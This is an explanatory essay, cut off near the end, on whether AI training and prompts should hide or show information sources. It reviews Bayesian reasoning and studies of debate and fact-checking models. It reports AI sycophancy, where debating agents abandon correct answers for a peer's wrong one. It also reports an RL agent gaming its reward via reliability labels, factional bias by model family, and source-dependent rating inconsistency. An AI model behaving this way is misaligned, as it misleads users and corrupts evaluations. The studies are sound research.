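# How Hiding or Showing Information Sources Changes What an AI Learns to Trust

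## Trusting a claim for its content or for its source

A large language model learns from text that contains many claims about the world, and it later encounters more claims in the documents and messages people give it. The support a text offers for a claim and the source of the text both affect whether the claim deserves belief. How much weight a model learns to give each depends partly on whether its developers let it see the source.

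For example, a model could be given three copies of a paragraph that argues a new drug is safe and describes the trials supporting that claim. One copy has no source, another is labeled "Source 7", and the third is labeled with the name of a famous medical journal. The copies are otherwise identical, so if the model's answers about the drug differ by more than chance, the difference in source labels is the cause.

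A model's rating of an argument can change with the named source. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rate the strength of a short argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing. The argument scored 0.65 out of 1 both with no source and when attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician of the liberal FDP. The same words scored 0.60 when attributed to Saskia Esken, a co-chair of the Social Democrats, and 0.58 when attributed to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a political foundation. These drops are small, and the ratings came one after another in a single conversation, where earlier versions could influence later ones. Loi treats the results of such runs only as a hypothesis to test. Only the prompt changed between ratings, not the model's training.

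Content-based trust means believing a claim to the degree that its evidence and reasoning support it, while reputation-based trust means believing it to the degree that one thinks its source is reliable. For a model, "believing" a claim can simply mean treating it as true, or probably true, in its output. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation, draws the same distinction between "what to believe" and "who to believe". It describes a reliable informant as competent, meaning that she has true information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. For example, an expert on Japanese prints is less reliable about a print she is selling.

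Reputation can rest on a track record or on status. Children as young as three rely on track records when they prefer informants who have been right before. Trust based on status requires no such history. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged strangers' trustworthiness from a photograph shown for a tenth of a second. Their judgements correlated well (0.73) with judgements made without time pressure, but this does not show whether such quick impressions have any basis.

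### Hidden, pseudonymous and named sources

A source identity is who or what a piece of information comes from, such as a website, a person, an institution, or another AI agent. A source label is the text that gives the model this identity or a rating of the source's reliability. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from experiments that change the label while keeping the content the same.

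The drug paragraph came with a hidden, pseudonymous or named source. The model isn't told who a hidden source is. A pseudonymous source has a tag, such as "Source 7", that stays the same whenever the source appears but reveals nothing else about it. A named source has a name the model already knows something about.

A pseudonym hides who a source is but, unlike anonymity, lets a reader connect the source's separate statements. Cooper (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a reference document for engineers, calls an individual anonymous when an observer cannot pick that individual out from a set of others with the same attributes. A pseudonym is a name that someone assumes in one context, unconnected to the names others know them by. An identifier like "x9z32vb" has no meaning of its own, yet anybody who sees it twice can link the two occasions. Cooper lists this kind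 of linking among the threats to privacy, but it is what makes a pseudonym useful for judging trust. The name "Source 7" carries no prestige when it first appears, but once it has been right in nineteen of twenty documents, a reader has grounds for believing the next one. A hidden source can have an equally good history, but nobody can connect that history with it.

All this requires each source to keep the same tag. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled online communities in which strangers meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can take a new name for free. Because cheats can escape a bad record by returning under a new name, established members have reason to distrust every newcomer, and even honest newcomers are treated poorly until they build a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players act maliciously or make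 occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this distrust of newcomers does. They propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community and that isn't linked to the person's real identity. The model concerns people who can gain from cheating, but part of it applies to language models. If developers reshuffle the tags with every document, the sources are effectively hidden, because no tag can build up a record.

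A pseudonym can be hard to distinguish from a name, because even an invented name can reveal what kind of source it belongs to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media accounts. No model could have known "Melvidra News Press" from its training, but the name shows that it is a newspaper. Research on credibility calls this presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report, such as a newspaper's circulation. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and things, first without sources and then with them, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. The invented names changed it through the prompt alone, with no retraining. A tag is therefore a pseudonym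 in the strict sense only if it gives no hint of what kind of source is behind it.

### How content and source combine

Probability theory gives a standard for how much a source ought to matter. It is easiest to state in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that a claim is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

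**posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the content × strength of the source**

The prior odds describe belief before reading, and the posterior odds describe belief after. Each "strength" is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) derive the general version of this result and stress that the two factors multiply, so a good source counts for more when its argument is good.

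Suppose the drug claim starts at even odds (prior odds of 1) and the content of the paragraph favours it 3 to 1. Suppose also that some sources are right 80% of the time and the rest are right 50% of the time. A source of the first kind is four times as likely to back a true claim as a false one. A source of the second kind is equally likely to back either, so its backing provides no evidence. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard model in which an unreliable source behaves like the second kind, as if it flipped a coin to decide what to assert.

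| What the reader knows about the source | Strength of the source | Posterior odds | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 4 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Hidden; both kinds equally common | about 1.9 | about 5.6 to 1 | about 85% |

The last row comes from averaging over the two kinds of source. An unknown source backs a true claim 65% of the time and a false one 35% of the time, a ratio of about 1.9. Over many such paragraphs 85% is the correct figure, so a reader who cannot see the sources is not systematically too trusting or too suspicious. But because the reader can't tell the two kinds apart, they believe the reliable source seven percentage points too little and the coin-flipper ten points too much.

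A pseudonym lets the reader recover some of this. If "Source 7" has been right on all five of its earlier claims, the chance that it is reliable rises from 50% to about 91%, and belief in the drug claim rises from 85% to 91%, almost what it would be if the reader knew the source's quality for certain. Knowing the source can also lower belief. Collins and colleagues discuss a rival model that allows for sources worse than chance. If a source is right only 20% of the time, its support divides the odds that the claim is true by four, and belief falls to 43% despite the favourable content.

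Multiplying the strength of the content by the strength of the source assumes that the source's backing adds something to the content. If the journal endorses the drug purely because of the trials in the paragraph, a reader who has already weighed those trials and then multiplies by the journal's reputation has counted them twice. In the extreme case of a mathematical proof, someone able to check every line has all the evidence the author had, so the strength of the source shrinks towards 1 whether the author is a professor or a schoolchild. Even if a reader does multiply, the source has little effect when the content is strong. With content that favours a claim 1,000 to 1, belief is 99.90% if the source is a coin-flipper and 99.98% if it is right 80% of the time. Outside mathematics, knowing the source usually still has some value, because a real expert is more likely to know of contrary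 evidence that the text leaves out and because few readers can judge every step.

Most content, unlike a proof, has to be judged partly by its source. An email reporting that fifty experiments found no side effects does not contain the experiments, so the reader has to trust the sender that they took place. The sender's reliability therefore limits how convincing the email can be. If a sender reports accurately six times in ten and flips a coin the other four, a reader who starts from even odds can never be more than 80% confident, no matter how many experiments the email mentions. Hahn and colleagues plot how confidence levels off for partly reliable sources, and they tested whether people's intuitions fit the theory. They asked 97 British sixth-form students how convincing an argument for a drug's safety should be when it cited one experiment or fifty, and when it came from the journal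 *Science* or from a circular email. Ratings were higher for fifty experiments than for one, and higher for *Science* than for the email. More evidence and a better source together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Content also changes what a reader thinks of the source. A claim that the Earth is flat, for example, is better evidence about the reliability of the person making it than about the shape of the Earth. Collins and colleagues found that people do revise their view of a source in this way. A reader may therefore have to judge a source's reliability partly from the text itself.

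### Training, prompting and shortcuts

Source labels can appear at several stages of a language model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and is rewarded for good ones. Each stage changes the parameters, so it can affect every later answer.

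Two other arrangements give the model information through the prompt, the text it reads when it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a typical version, in which the prompt labels each earlier answer as the model's own or a peer's, and the debate ends in a majority vote.

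Training can teach a model to use source labels as a shortcut, meaning a cue that went with the right answer in training but does not make an answer right. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a case where such a shortcut could easily form. Its models judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and each piece of evidence carries a reliability label such as HIGH or LOW. In the 311 claims used for reinforcement learning, the correct answer for every claim with a LOW source was "refutes". A model could get the reward on those claims by spotting the word LOW and ignoring the evidence, but it would then go wrong when a LOW source reported something true.

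A label swap detects this sort of reliance by changing only the source label and checking whether the model's output changes. Su and colleagues swap HIGH and LOW and leave the evidence texts and source names unchanged. They also have the model always pick its most probable next word, so that chance doesn't affect the comparison. One claim they test is that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence is two figures above 5,000 from the agency's own website. When the site was labelled HIGH, the model answered that the evidence supported the claim, with a confidence of 0.95. When it was labelled LOW, the model answered that there was not enough information and asked for more evidence, and its confidence fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 across training runs.

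By the Bayesian standard, some response to the label is proper, because a less reliable source should leave the reader less sure. Su and colleagues accept the lower confidence and the request for more evidence, and object only to the change of verdict. In another of their cases, about social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis, raising the reliability label on a single Facebook post changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes" while confidence stayed at 0.95. "Refutes" was the correct verdict. A label swap shows that an answer depends on the label, but finding out whether the answer is correct requires a separate check.

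The same experiments show why hiding or discounting a source in the prompt differs from doing so in training. Su and colleagues first told the model in its prompt that the verdict should follow the evidence and that the labels should affect only confidence and search. In their smaller reinforcement-trained model, with 4 billion parameters, the share of confident verdicts that changed when the labels were swapped rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "not enough information", probably because the prompt also advised against committing to a verdict on low-rated evidence alone. They then trained the model on each labelled claim twice, with original and swapped labels and the same correct verdict. This cut the verdict changes by 7–35% in four of six test settings. They detected no effect in a model twice the size, so it is still unclear how well the training remedy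 works.

Hiding a source also has different effects in training and in a prompt. A developer who strips web addresses out of the pretraining text removes one way for the model to learn which sites to trust. A user who deletes a name from a prompt withholds that cue for one answer, but doesn't change what the model has already learned. Choi and colleagues remove the "self" and "peer" markers from a debate without retraining the models. Their results are therefore good evidence about how to run a debate among existing models, but little evidence about what a model would come to rely on if it had never seen such markers.

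Developers can handle source labels in three main ways. They can hide the source, as Choi and colleagues do in debate, so that models judge a claim by its evidence and reasoning. They can show the source, which Loi defends by arguing that models mostly deal in testimony they cannot check, and that the speaker's identity is then part of the evidence. The third option, from Su and colleagues, is to show the source and let it change the model's confidence and its search for more evidence, but base the answer on the content alone.

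## The case for hiding who said it

The argument for hiding the source has four premises:

1. An answer is right or wrong because of its content.
2. The identity of whoever gave the answer only correlates with whether it is right.
3. A system that learns from examples tends to use the cheapest cue, even when a better one is available.
4. Without the cheap cue, the system has to read the content.

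For questions with a definite answer, it is hard to dispute that a claim's content determines whether it is correct. The source's identity matters only indirectly, because experts study the evidence that facts leave, and their opinions come to reflect it. Once a reader has that evidence and can judge it, as with a mathematical proof, the expert's opinion adds little. Statisticians call this "screening off".

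But a source that adds little does no harm either, so the reason to hide it has to come from how models learn.

### Do models take the cheaper cue?

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained small neural networks to sort artificial data into two categories. They distinguished how reliably a feature indicates the right category from how easily a network can extract it. In one set of runs, the main feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would, and this excess was greater in deeper networks. When the shortcut was easy enough to extract, networks could rely on it more than on the more reliable feature. An image classifier also relied too much on the colour of a large circle when a smaller square was the better guide.

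None of these were language models, but a name at the top of a document looks like the same sort of cue. It is a few words long and always in the same place, whereas a model has to follow an argument to judge it.

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, to classify news articles as reliable or unreliable from the headline and text. Each article was labelled with the rating of the site it came from. The model was right 96.9% of the time on articles from sites that also appeared in the training data, but its accuracy averaged 80.4% on articles from new sites. Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the ratings among the sites at random, so that they no longer reflected reliability, and trained the model again. It still scored 95.0%, which it could do only by recognising each site and remembering its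 rating.

This result comes from training, and it shows how readily a language model learns to identify sources. It doesn't show a model relying on a worse cue when a better one was available, because the site completely determined the answer in this dataset. The result also casts doubt on the last premise, since deleting a source label may not hide the source. The model received no label, so it must have recognised the sites from the articles themselves, perhaps from their style or usual topics.

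Older work removed names during training to force a model to read the text. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) turned news articles into fill-in-the-blank questions, but a model could often guess the missing word without the article. For example, "cancer" is a good guess when a question from the *Daily Mail* asks what something might cure. The researchers therefore replaced names in the articles with markers such as "ent212" and kept reshuffling the markers so that none could acquire a meaning. The names belonged to people and things in the news, not to sources, so this is only an analogy for hiding sources.

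The markers did block the guessing, but the models learned something fairly shallow instead. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, trained a simple neural network on the same data. It answered 73.6% of the CNN questions and 76.6% of the *Daily Mail* questions correctly. They concluded that systems like theirs mostly matched the question to a single sentence and did not follow the article as a whole. They also found that the markers made a few questions almost unanswerable, even for a person. When a model loses one easy cue, it uses something else, which may just be the next easiest cue.

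### Hiding identity in a debate

Choi and colleagues give the most detailed argument for hiding sources. Their paper, first released in October 2025, applies it to multi-agent debate, and they change only the prompt, not any model's training. In the main experiments, five agents, all copies of the same language model, answer a question. Each agent then sees its own answer and one other agent's, with the reasoning behind both, and answers again.

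The standard prompt introduces the agent's earlier answer as "your most recent opinion" and puts the peer's answer under a separate heading for other agents' opinions. The anonymised prompt puts both under one heading, as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order. Neither number consistently refers to the same agent across prompts, so the sources are hidden rather than pseudonymous. Style also reveals less about the source than it did for the news sites, because every agent is the same model.

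Conformity is the share of disagreements in which an agent switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two rates can add up to less than 100%, because an agent can also switch to a third answer.

A high rate of conformity isn't necessarily a fault, because the peer may have had the better answer, or the agent may have been unsure and would have changed its mind anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) makes this point by comparing how answers change after a model sees its peers' answers with how they change when it reconsiders alone. Choi and colleagues therefore need a way to separate the effect of the labels from other causes.

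They do this by treating an agent as if it held some amount of belief in each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total belief. After reading the two earlier answers, the agent adds one weight to its belief in its own earlier answer and another to its belief in its peer's. If the labels made no difference, the two weights would be equal.

Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 3 in its own answer, 2 in its peer's and 1 in all the others. With labels, it gives its own earlier answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 4. Without labels, it can't tell which answer is its own, so it gives each a weight of 2.5.

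| | Own answer | Peer's answer | Other answers | Conformity minus obstinacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | – |
| With labels (weights 1 and 4) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | +0.18 |
| Without labels (2.5 each) | 5.5 of 11 (50%) | 4.5 of 11 (41%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | −0.09 |

With labels, an agent that favoured its own answer now favours its peer's. The gap between conformity and obstinacy splits into two parts:

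**gap = (belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer + weight on peer − weight on self) ÷ total**

The first part, the belief difference, is 2 − 3 = −1, which pulls the agent towards its own answer. The second part, the identity bias, is 4 − 1 = 3, which pulls the agent towards its peer's answer. Together they give 2 out of 11, or 0.18. Equal weights remove the identity bias and leave only the belief difference, −1 out of 11.

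The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. Here it is 0.18 − (−0.09) = 0.27, or 3 out of 11. A positive coefficient means that the labels push agents towards their peers, which Choi and colleagues call sycophancy, and a negative one means a push towards their own earlier answers, or self-bias.

The subtraction exactly isolates the identity bias only if both prompts add the same total weight. If the anonymised prompt made the agent give both answers less weight, 1 each, the coefficient would be 0.31 instead of 0.27.

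A larger limitation is that the weights depend on who gave an answer, not on how good the reasoning was. An agent that ignored the arguments and chose at random between two unlabelled answers would show no identity bias. Choi and colleagues suggest weights based on response quality as a later extension.

### What changed without the labels

The experiments covered five open models: Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen, 7B and 32B. All are small and far weaker than today's leading systems. The questions came from four standard tests: GPQA (graduate-level science), the professional medicine part of MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The medical questions gave these results:

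| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels | Identity Bias Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.200 |
| Llama-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.015 |

With labels, Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without them, it did each about half the time. Across all four tests, the labels pushed models towards their peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions were Mistral-7B, which the labels pushed towards its own answers, slightly in medicine and more in mathematics. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the size of the gap between the rates of switching and keeping fell from about 0.23 with labels to about 0.07 without them.

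Llama-8B fits less well, because its gap on medical questions ended up as far from zero as it began, but on the opposite side. If copies of one model can't tell whose answer is whose, they should on average choose their peer's answer as often as their own. The remaining gap must come from chance or from something the equations leave out, and Choi and colleagues give no margins of error that would help show which. Half of Llama-8B's coefficient comes from this overshoot, so 0.307 probably overstates how much the labels had biased it towards its peer.

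One published transcript shows the pull towards a peer. Llama-8B agents discuss a seven-month-old with persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection. One agent correctly blames a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer chooses fructose intolerance, although its own reasoning points to the milk formula. With labels, the first agent works through the options again and reaches the right answer, but then switches to fructose intolerance after "considering the agents' opinions". Without labels, it compares the two explanations and keeps the right answer.

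A good debater gives up a wrong answer more readily than a right one. For Qwen-32B on medical questions, hiding the labels cut the rate of switching from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but cut the rate of switching from wrong to right by only 14.9%. This is better evidence that the agents were reading the content than the shrinking gap is, because an agent switching at random would drop right answers as often as wrong ones.

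Choi and colleagues checked final accuracy for three of the models and found that hiding who said what left it largely unchanged. Harmful switches can become less frequent without changing final accuracy if disagreements are rare, or if the majority vote would have overruled the agents that switched.

They also prove that, under their equations, hiding identity does not raise expected accuracy. For example, an agent might start with 3 of its 6 units of weight on answer A. Its peer is a copy with the same beliefs, so each has a 50% chance of giving answer A. The agent then adds 5 units, divided between its own answer and its peer's. However it divides them, 2.5 go to answer A on average. That brings A's share to 5.5 out of 11, which is still half. But the proof treats a debate as a count of answers, so it can't rule out that agents who read one another's arguments more carefully would do better.

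Hiding the labels sometimes led to worse answers. Choi and colleagues examined five science questions on which a Llama-8B agent kept a right answer when it saw the labels but abandoned it when they were hidden. In four of the five, the agent gave the responses equal weight and settled on a wrong one. They attribute this to the model's tendency to be swayed by persuasive but flawed arguments. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that hiding the source helps only as far as the model can judge the responses on their content.

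### Larger and mixed groups

Identity bias grew in a second round of debate, when agents were responding to answers that the labels had already influenced. But when Choi and colleagues gave Qwen-7B agents four disagreeing peers instead of one, the bias coefficient fell on every test, although they warn in the main text of their paper that the bias can compound as peers are added.

The coefficient can be smaller even when the agents are under just as much pressure. Suppose an agent sees no labels and gives every answer a weight of 1. If four peers disagree with it, their answers still outweigh its own by 4 to 1. The majority's influence is present with or without labels, so subtracting one gap from the other largely removes it from the coefficient.

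Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. When the prompt didn't identify the peers, the models dropped their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The figure rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in a different one. The groups could be the model's own family versus GPT models, AI versus humans, or simply Blue versus Green.

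The models made fewer errors when they were shown that the peers were outsiders than when this was hidden. But they were discounting outsiders rather than checking the outsiders' answers, and the majority in this experiment was always wrong. If the outsiders had been right, the same discount would presumably have led to more errors.

Asking the models to reason step by step did more than hiding the groups. It halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and made most of the group effects too small to detect. This result may not carry over to debates in which agents exchange full arguments, because Choi and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning and their labels still had large effects.

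Stronger support for hiding comes from groups that mix different models. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had between 9 and 25 agents play two games, one where they had to agree on a leader and one where they had to agree on whom to vote out. Agents gained nothing by siding with their own model family, but when the prompt showed each agent's family, the groups split into factions along those lines. This happened even when the researchers shuffled the labels so they no longer matched the real models, or replaced them with colours. Without labels, the factions disappeared. Labels cut the success rate from 96% to 81% and increased the amount of text the agents generated by 55%.

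These games have no correct answer, so they show that labels can disrupt cooperation but not that labels lead agents away from the truth. The hidden cue also differed from the one in Choi and colleagues' debates. Removing the family labels hid each agent's group but left the agents in effect pseudonymous, since they still had to vote for particular peers and so could tell one another apart.

The evidence for hiding names is weaker in more capable models. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, adapted the Identity Bias Coefficient to a system in which three agents score political statements, read one another's scores and revise their own. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2. When all three agents ran on the same model, removing every model name reduced their movement towards one another by 0.03 to 0.09 points on scales from −2 to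 2. When each agent ran on a different model, removing the names increased the movement by 0.03 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The agents moved 0.2 to 0.65 points towards their peers with or without the names, so the names can account for only a small part of the movement. However, each agent could still tell its own scores from those of its peers, so the study did not directly test the effect of the labels that Choi and colleagues removed.

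### Training and expertise

None of these experiments with groups of agents changed how a model was trained, so they can't test whether a model trained without seeing who said what would judge content better.

Hiding identity also removed little information about the answer in the main debates, because the agents were copies of one model and a peer was as likely to be right as the agent itself. Giving both answers equal weight is sensible in that case, but it would be a mistake if one agent were right 80% of the time and the other 50%, especially if the agents could learn this from each other's track records.

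Choi and colleagues tested whether hiding identity prevents agents from listening to an expert. They gave Qwen-7B agents different personas for the medical questions, including a doctor and a general assistant. With identity labels, agents switched to the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and to the assistant's in 64%. Without labels, these rates fell to 35% and 43%, a drop of about a third in both cases, so hiding identity did not reduce deference to the doctor in particular.

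But the doctor persona and the other persona both scored about 80% on the medical questions, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, so the agents had no reason to prefer one to the other. The agents also may not have known which peer was the doctor. Each persona was part of an agent's own instructions, and the paper's standard debate prompt introduces a peer only as another agent. Unless the researchers changed that prompt for this test, an agent could have recognised the doctor only from the wording of its answers. The test therefore may not show how agents respond to credentials they can see.

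Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it reflects a real difference in expertise. They want to separate its influence from that of the arguments, so that designers can control or remove it when necessary, rather than abolish identity signals. They leave tests with larger differences in expertise to future work. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the coordinating software records the agents' identities, while the agents see only descriptions of each peer's task-relevant abilities. Such a description is still a source label, though, and it is useful only if agents are right to trust some peers more than others.

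## The case for showing who said it

Hiding a source does little harm when readers can check its claims themselves, or when every source is equally reliable, as in Choi and colleagues' debates. But much of what a language model reads consists of claims it cannot check, from sources that differ widely in reliability.

Seeing the source can help a reader judge whether the speaker is in a position to know, whether the speaker has a motive to mislead, how often the speaker has been right before, and whether several reports come from different speakers. The first two judgments require a name, or at least a description, but a lasting pseudonym is enough for the others.

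### Claims the reader cannot check

Philosophers disagree about when to trust testimony, their term for what people tell one another. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that hearers have no general right to assume that a speaker is trustworthy and should watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Tyler Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Hiding the speaker causes trouble on either view, because it leaves Fricker's hearer much less to assess and may keep Burge's hearer from learning of a good reason for doubt.

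In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers the harder case of a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. The novice could look at the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. A novice who can't see who the experts are has little to go on except the arguments, which often rest on premises only an expert can judge. The novice may notice that one expert answers objections more smoothly, but that is weak evidence that the expert is right. Choi and colleagues saw something similar when a Llama-8B agent lost its labels and gave up right answers for persuasive wrong ones.

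Loi applies this reasoning to language models and argues that ignoring the source is a substantive policy, not a neutral default. As in the drug example, a reader who ignores the source trusts good sources too little and bad ones too much. Loi accepts ignoring the source for claims that a reader can verify by inspection, such as a proof. When an argument combines checkable logic with premises that the model has to take on trust, Loi would have the model judge the logic without regard to the source, use the source to judge those premises, and say which parts it judged which way.

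A name can also change how strongly a statement counts as evidence. Loi gives the example of a tobacco executive who admits that smoking is a health risk. Suppose a tobacco company would make this admission 10% of the time if cigarettes were harmful and 0.1% of the time if they were not. The admission then multiplies the odds of harm by 100, whereas the company's assurance that cigarettes are safe multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.1. A reader who did not know that a tobacco company was speaking would have no reason to treat the two statements so differently. A pseudonym such as "Source 7" would not help much, because the reader still would not know the speaker's interests. Loi adds that the inference works only if the speaker really made the statement and lost something by making it.

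However, a reader who cannot check a claim often cannot check the speaker either. Credentials come from other experts, whom the reader must also trust. A language model's impression of a newspaper or a university comes largely from what other people wrote about it, which may reflect fame as much as accuracy. Showing the name could then lead a reader who judges the argument poorly to rely instead on a poor judgement of the source.

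Loi's audit of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, gives this worry some support, though it changed only prompts, not training. In nearly all of its 26 conversations, an automated auditor asked the model to rate one policy argument seven times, once with no source and six times with different political or expert sources. The widest spread came from an argument that governments should worry most about hostile AI capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 0.65 with no source, 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. GPT-4o's ratings of the same argument ranged only from 0.70 to 0.82.

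Some of this could be reasonable, since a cybersecurity agency knows about hostile uses of AI. But Claude Sonnet 4 was not consistent. The argument for Germany's borrowing limit lost points when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, whose party usually takes the other side. When an argument for loosening the limit was attributed to Christian Lindner, against his party's usual line, its rating rose from 0.65 to 0.75. In its written explanations, the model treated an unexpected position as a reason for doubt in some conversations and for extra credit in another. In eight conversations, the source made no difference.

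The January 2026 version of Loi's paper made the stronger claims that Claude penalised left-leaning sources about three times as heavily as conservative ones, and that both models stopped responding to sources when they noticed the test. Loi withdrew both claims in October 2026 after rechecking the raw logs. A larger preregistered study by Loi has since collected 2,976 ratings from five chat systems and one specialised evaluator. It found that a source's effect depends on the argument attributed to it. Every rating in that study involved a named source, so the study can compare the effects of different names but cannot show what hiding them would do.

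### Track records without an answer key

A novice can best judge an expert by their track record. Goldman points out that someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

Often the reader has only sources that disagree and no independent way to check which is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability even then. Their example was doctors who record different things about the same patient when nobody knows the truth. Their procedure uses provisional answers to estimate how reliable each source is, uses those estimates to improve the answers, and repeats.

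Suppose three sources each answer four multiple-choice questions with options A to D:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | B | B | B |
| Question 2 | D | D | A |
| Question 3 | A | C | A |
| Question 4 | C | A | D |

The procedure starts by counting all votes equally. This gives B, D and A for the first three questions and a three-way tie on the fourth, where each answer gets a probability of one third. Source 1 matches the leading answer on the first three questions and gets a third of a point for the tie, so its estimated accuracy is 3.33 out of 4, or 83%. Sources 2 and 3 each get 2.33 out of 4, or 58%.

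The next step counts the votes again, but now gives more weight to more accurate sources. If mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, a source with 83% accuracy is 15 times as likely to choose C when C is right as when some other option is. For a source with 58% accuracy, the ratio is 4.2. On question 4, C therefore gets a weight of 15, A and D get 4.2 each, and B, which nobody chose, gets 1. The probability of C rises from 33% to 15 out of 24.4, or 61%. The new probabilities for all four questions then give new accuracies, and so on:

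| Pass | Accuracy of Source 1 | Accuracy of Sources 2 and 3 | Probability that C is right on question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 58% | 61% |
| 2 | 86% | 53% | 69% |
| 3 | 88% | 52% | 74% |

This is a simplified version. Dawid and Skene estimate how common each answer is and a separate rate for each kind of mistake a source makes. With only four questions, the procedure's estimates eventually become far too confident, settling on 100% for Source 1 and 50% for the others. It needs many more questions to be useful.

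The table works only because each column belongs to a single source. If the reader could not tell which answers came from the same source, all votes would count equally and question 4 would stay tied. But the calculation does not depend on who Source 1 is.

Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use the same idea to choose documents for a language model. Without an answer key, their system alternates between estimating the answers to a set of questions and estimating each source's reliability. For new questions, it retrieves documents from a few of the more reliable sources and takes a weighted vote. Software outside the language model keeps the records and weights the votes, so the system's success does not show that a model has learned to do either.

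Both methods treat agreement as a sign of truth, which is reasonable only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose Source 1 is always right, while Sources 2 and 3 copy their answers from the same database, which is right half the time. Sources 2 and 3 outvote Source 1 whenever they disagree with it. The procedure then rates Sources 2 and 3 as perfect and Source 1 as right only half the time.

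### Ten reports from one witness

Suppose ten independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time about yes-or-no questions, and all ten say a claim is true. Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten reports raise even odds to about 58 to 1, or 98%. If one witness wrote all ten reports, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A reader who sees ten unsigned reports can't tell these cases apart, but the same pseudonym on all ten would show that they came from one witness.

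Goldman treats the related case of a guru whose followers repeat everything he says. Once the guru has spoken, the strength of a follower's agreement is:

**chance that the follower agrees if the guru is right ÷ chance that the follower agrees if the guru is wrong**

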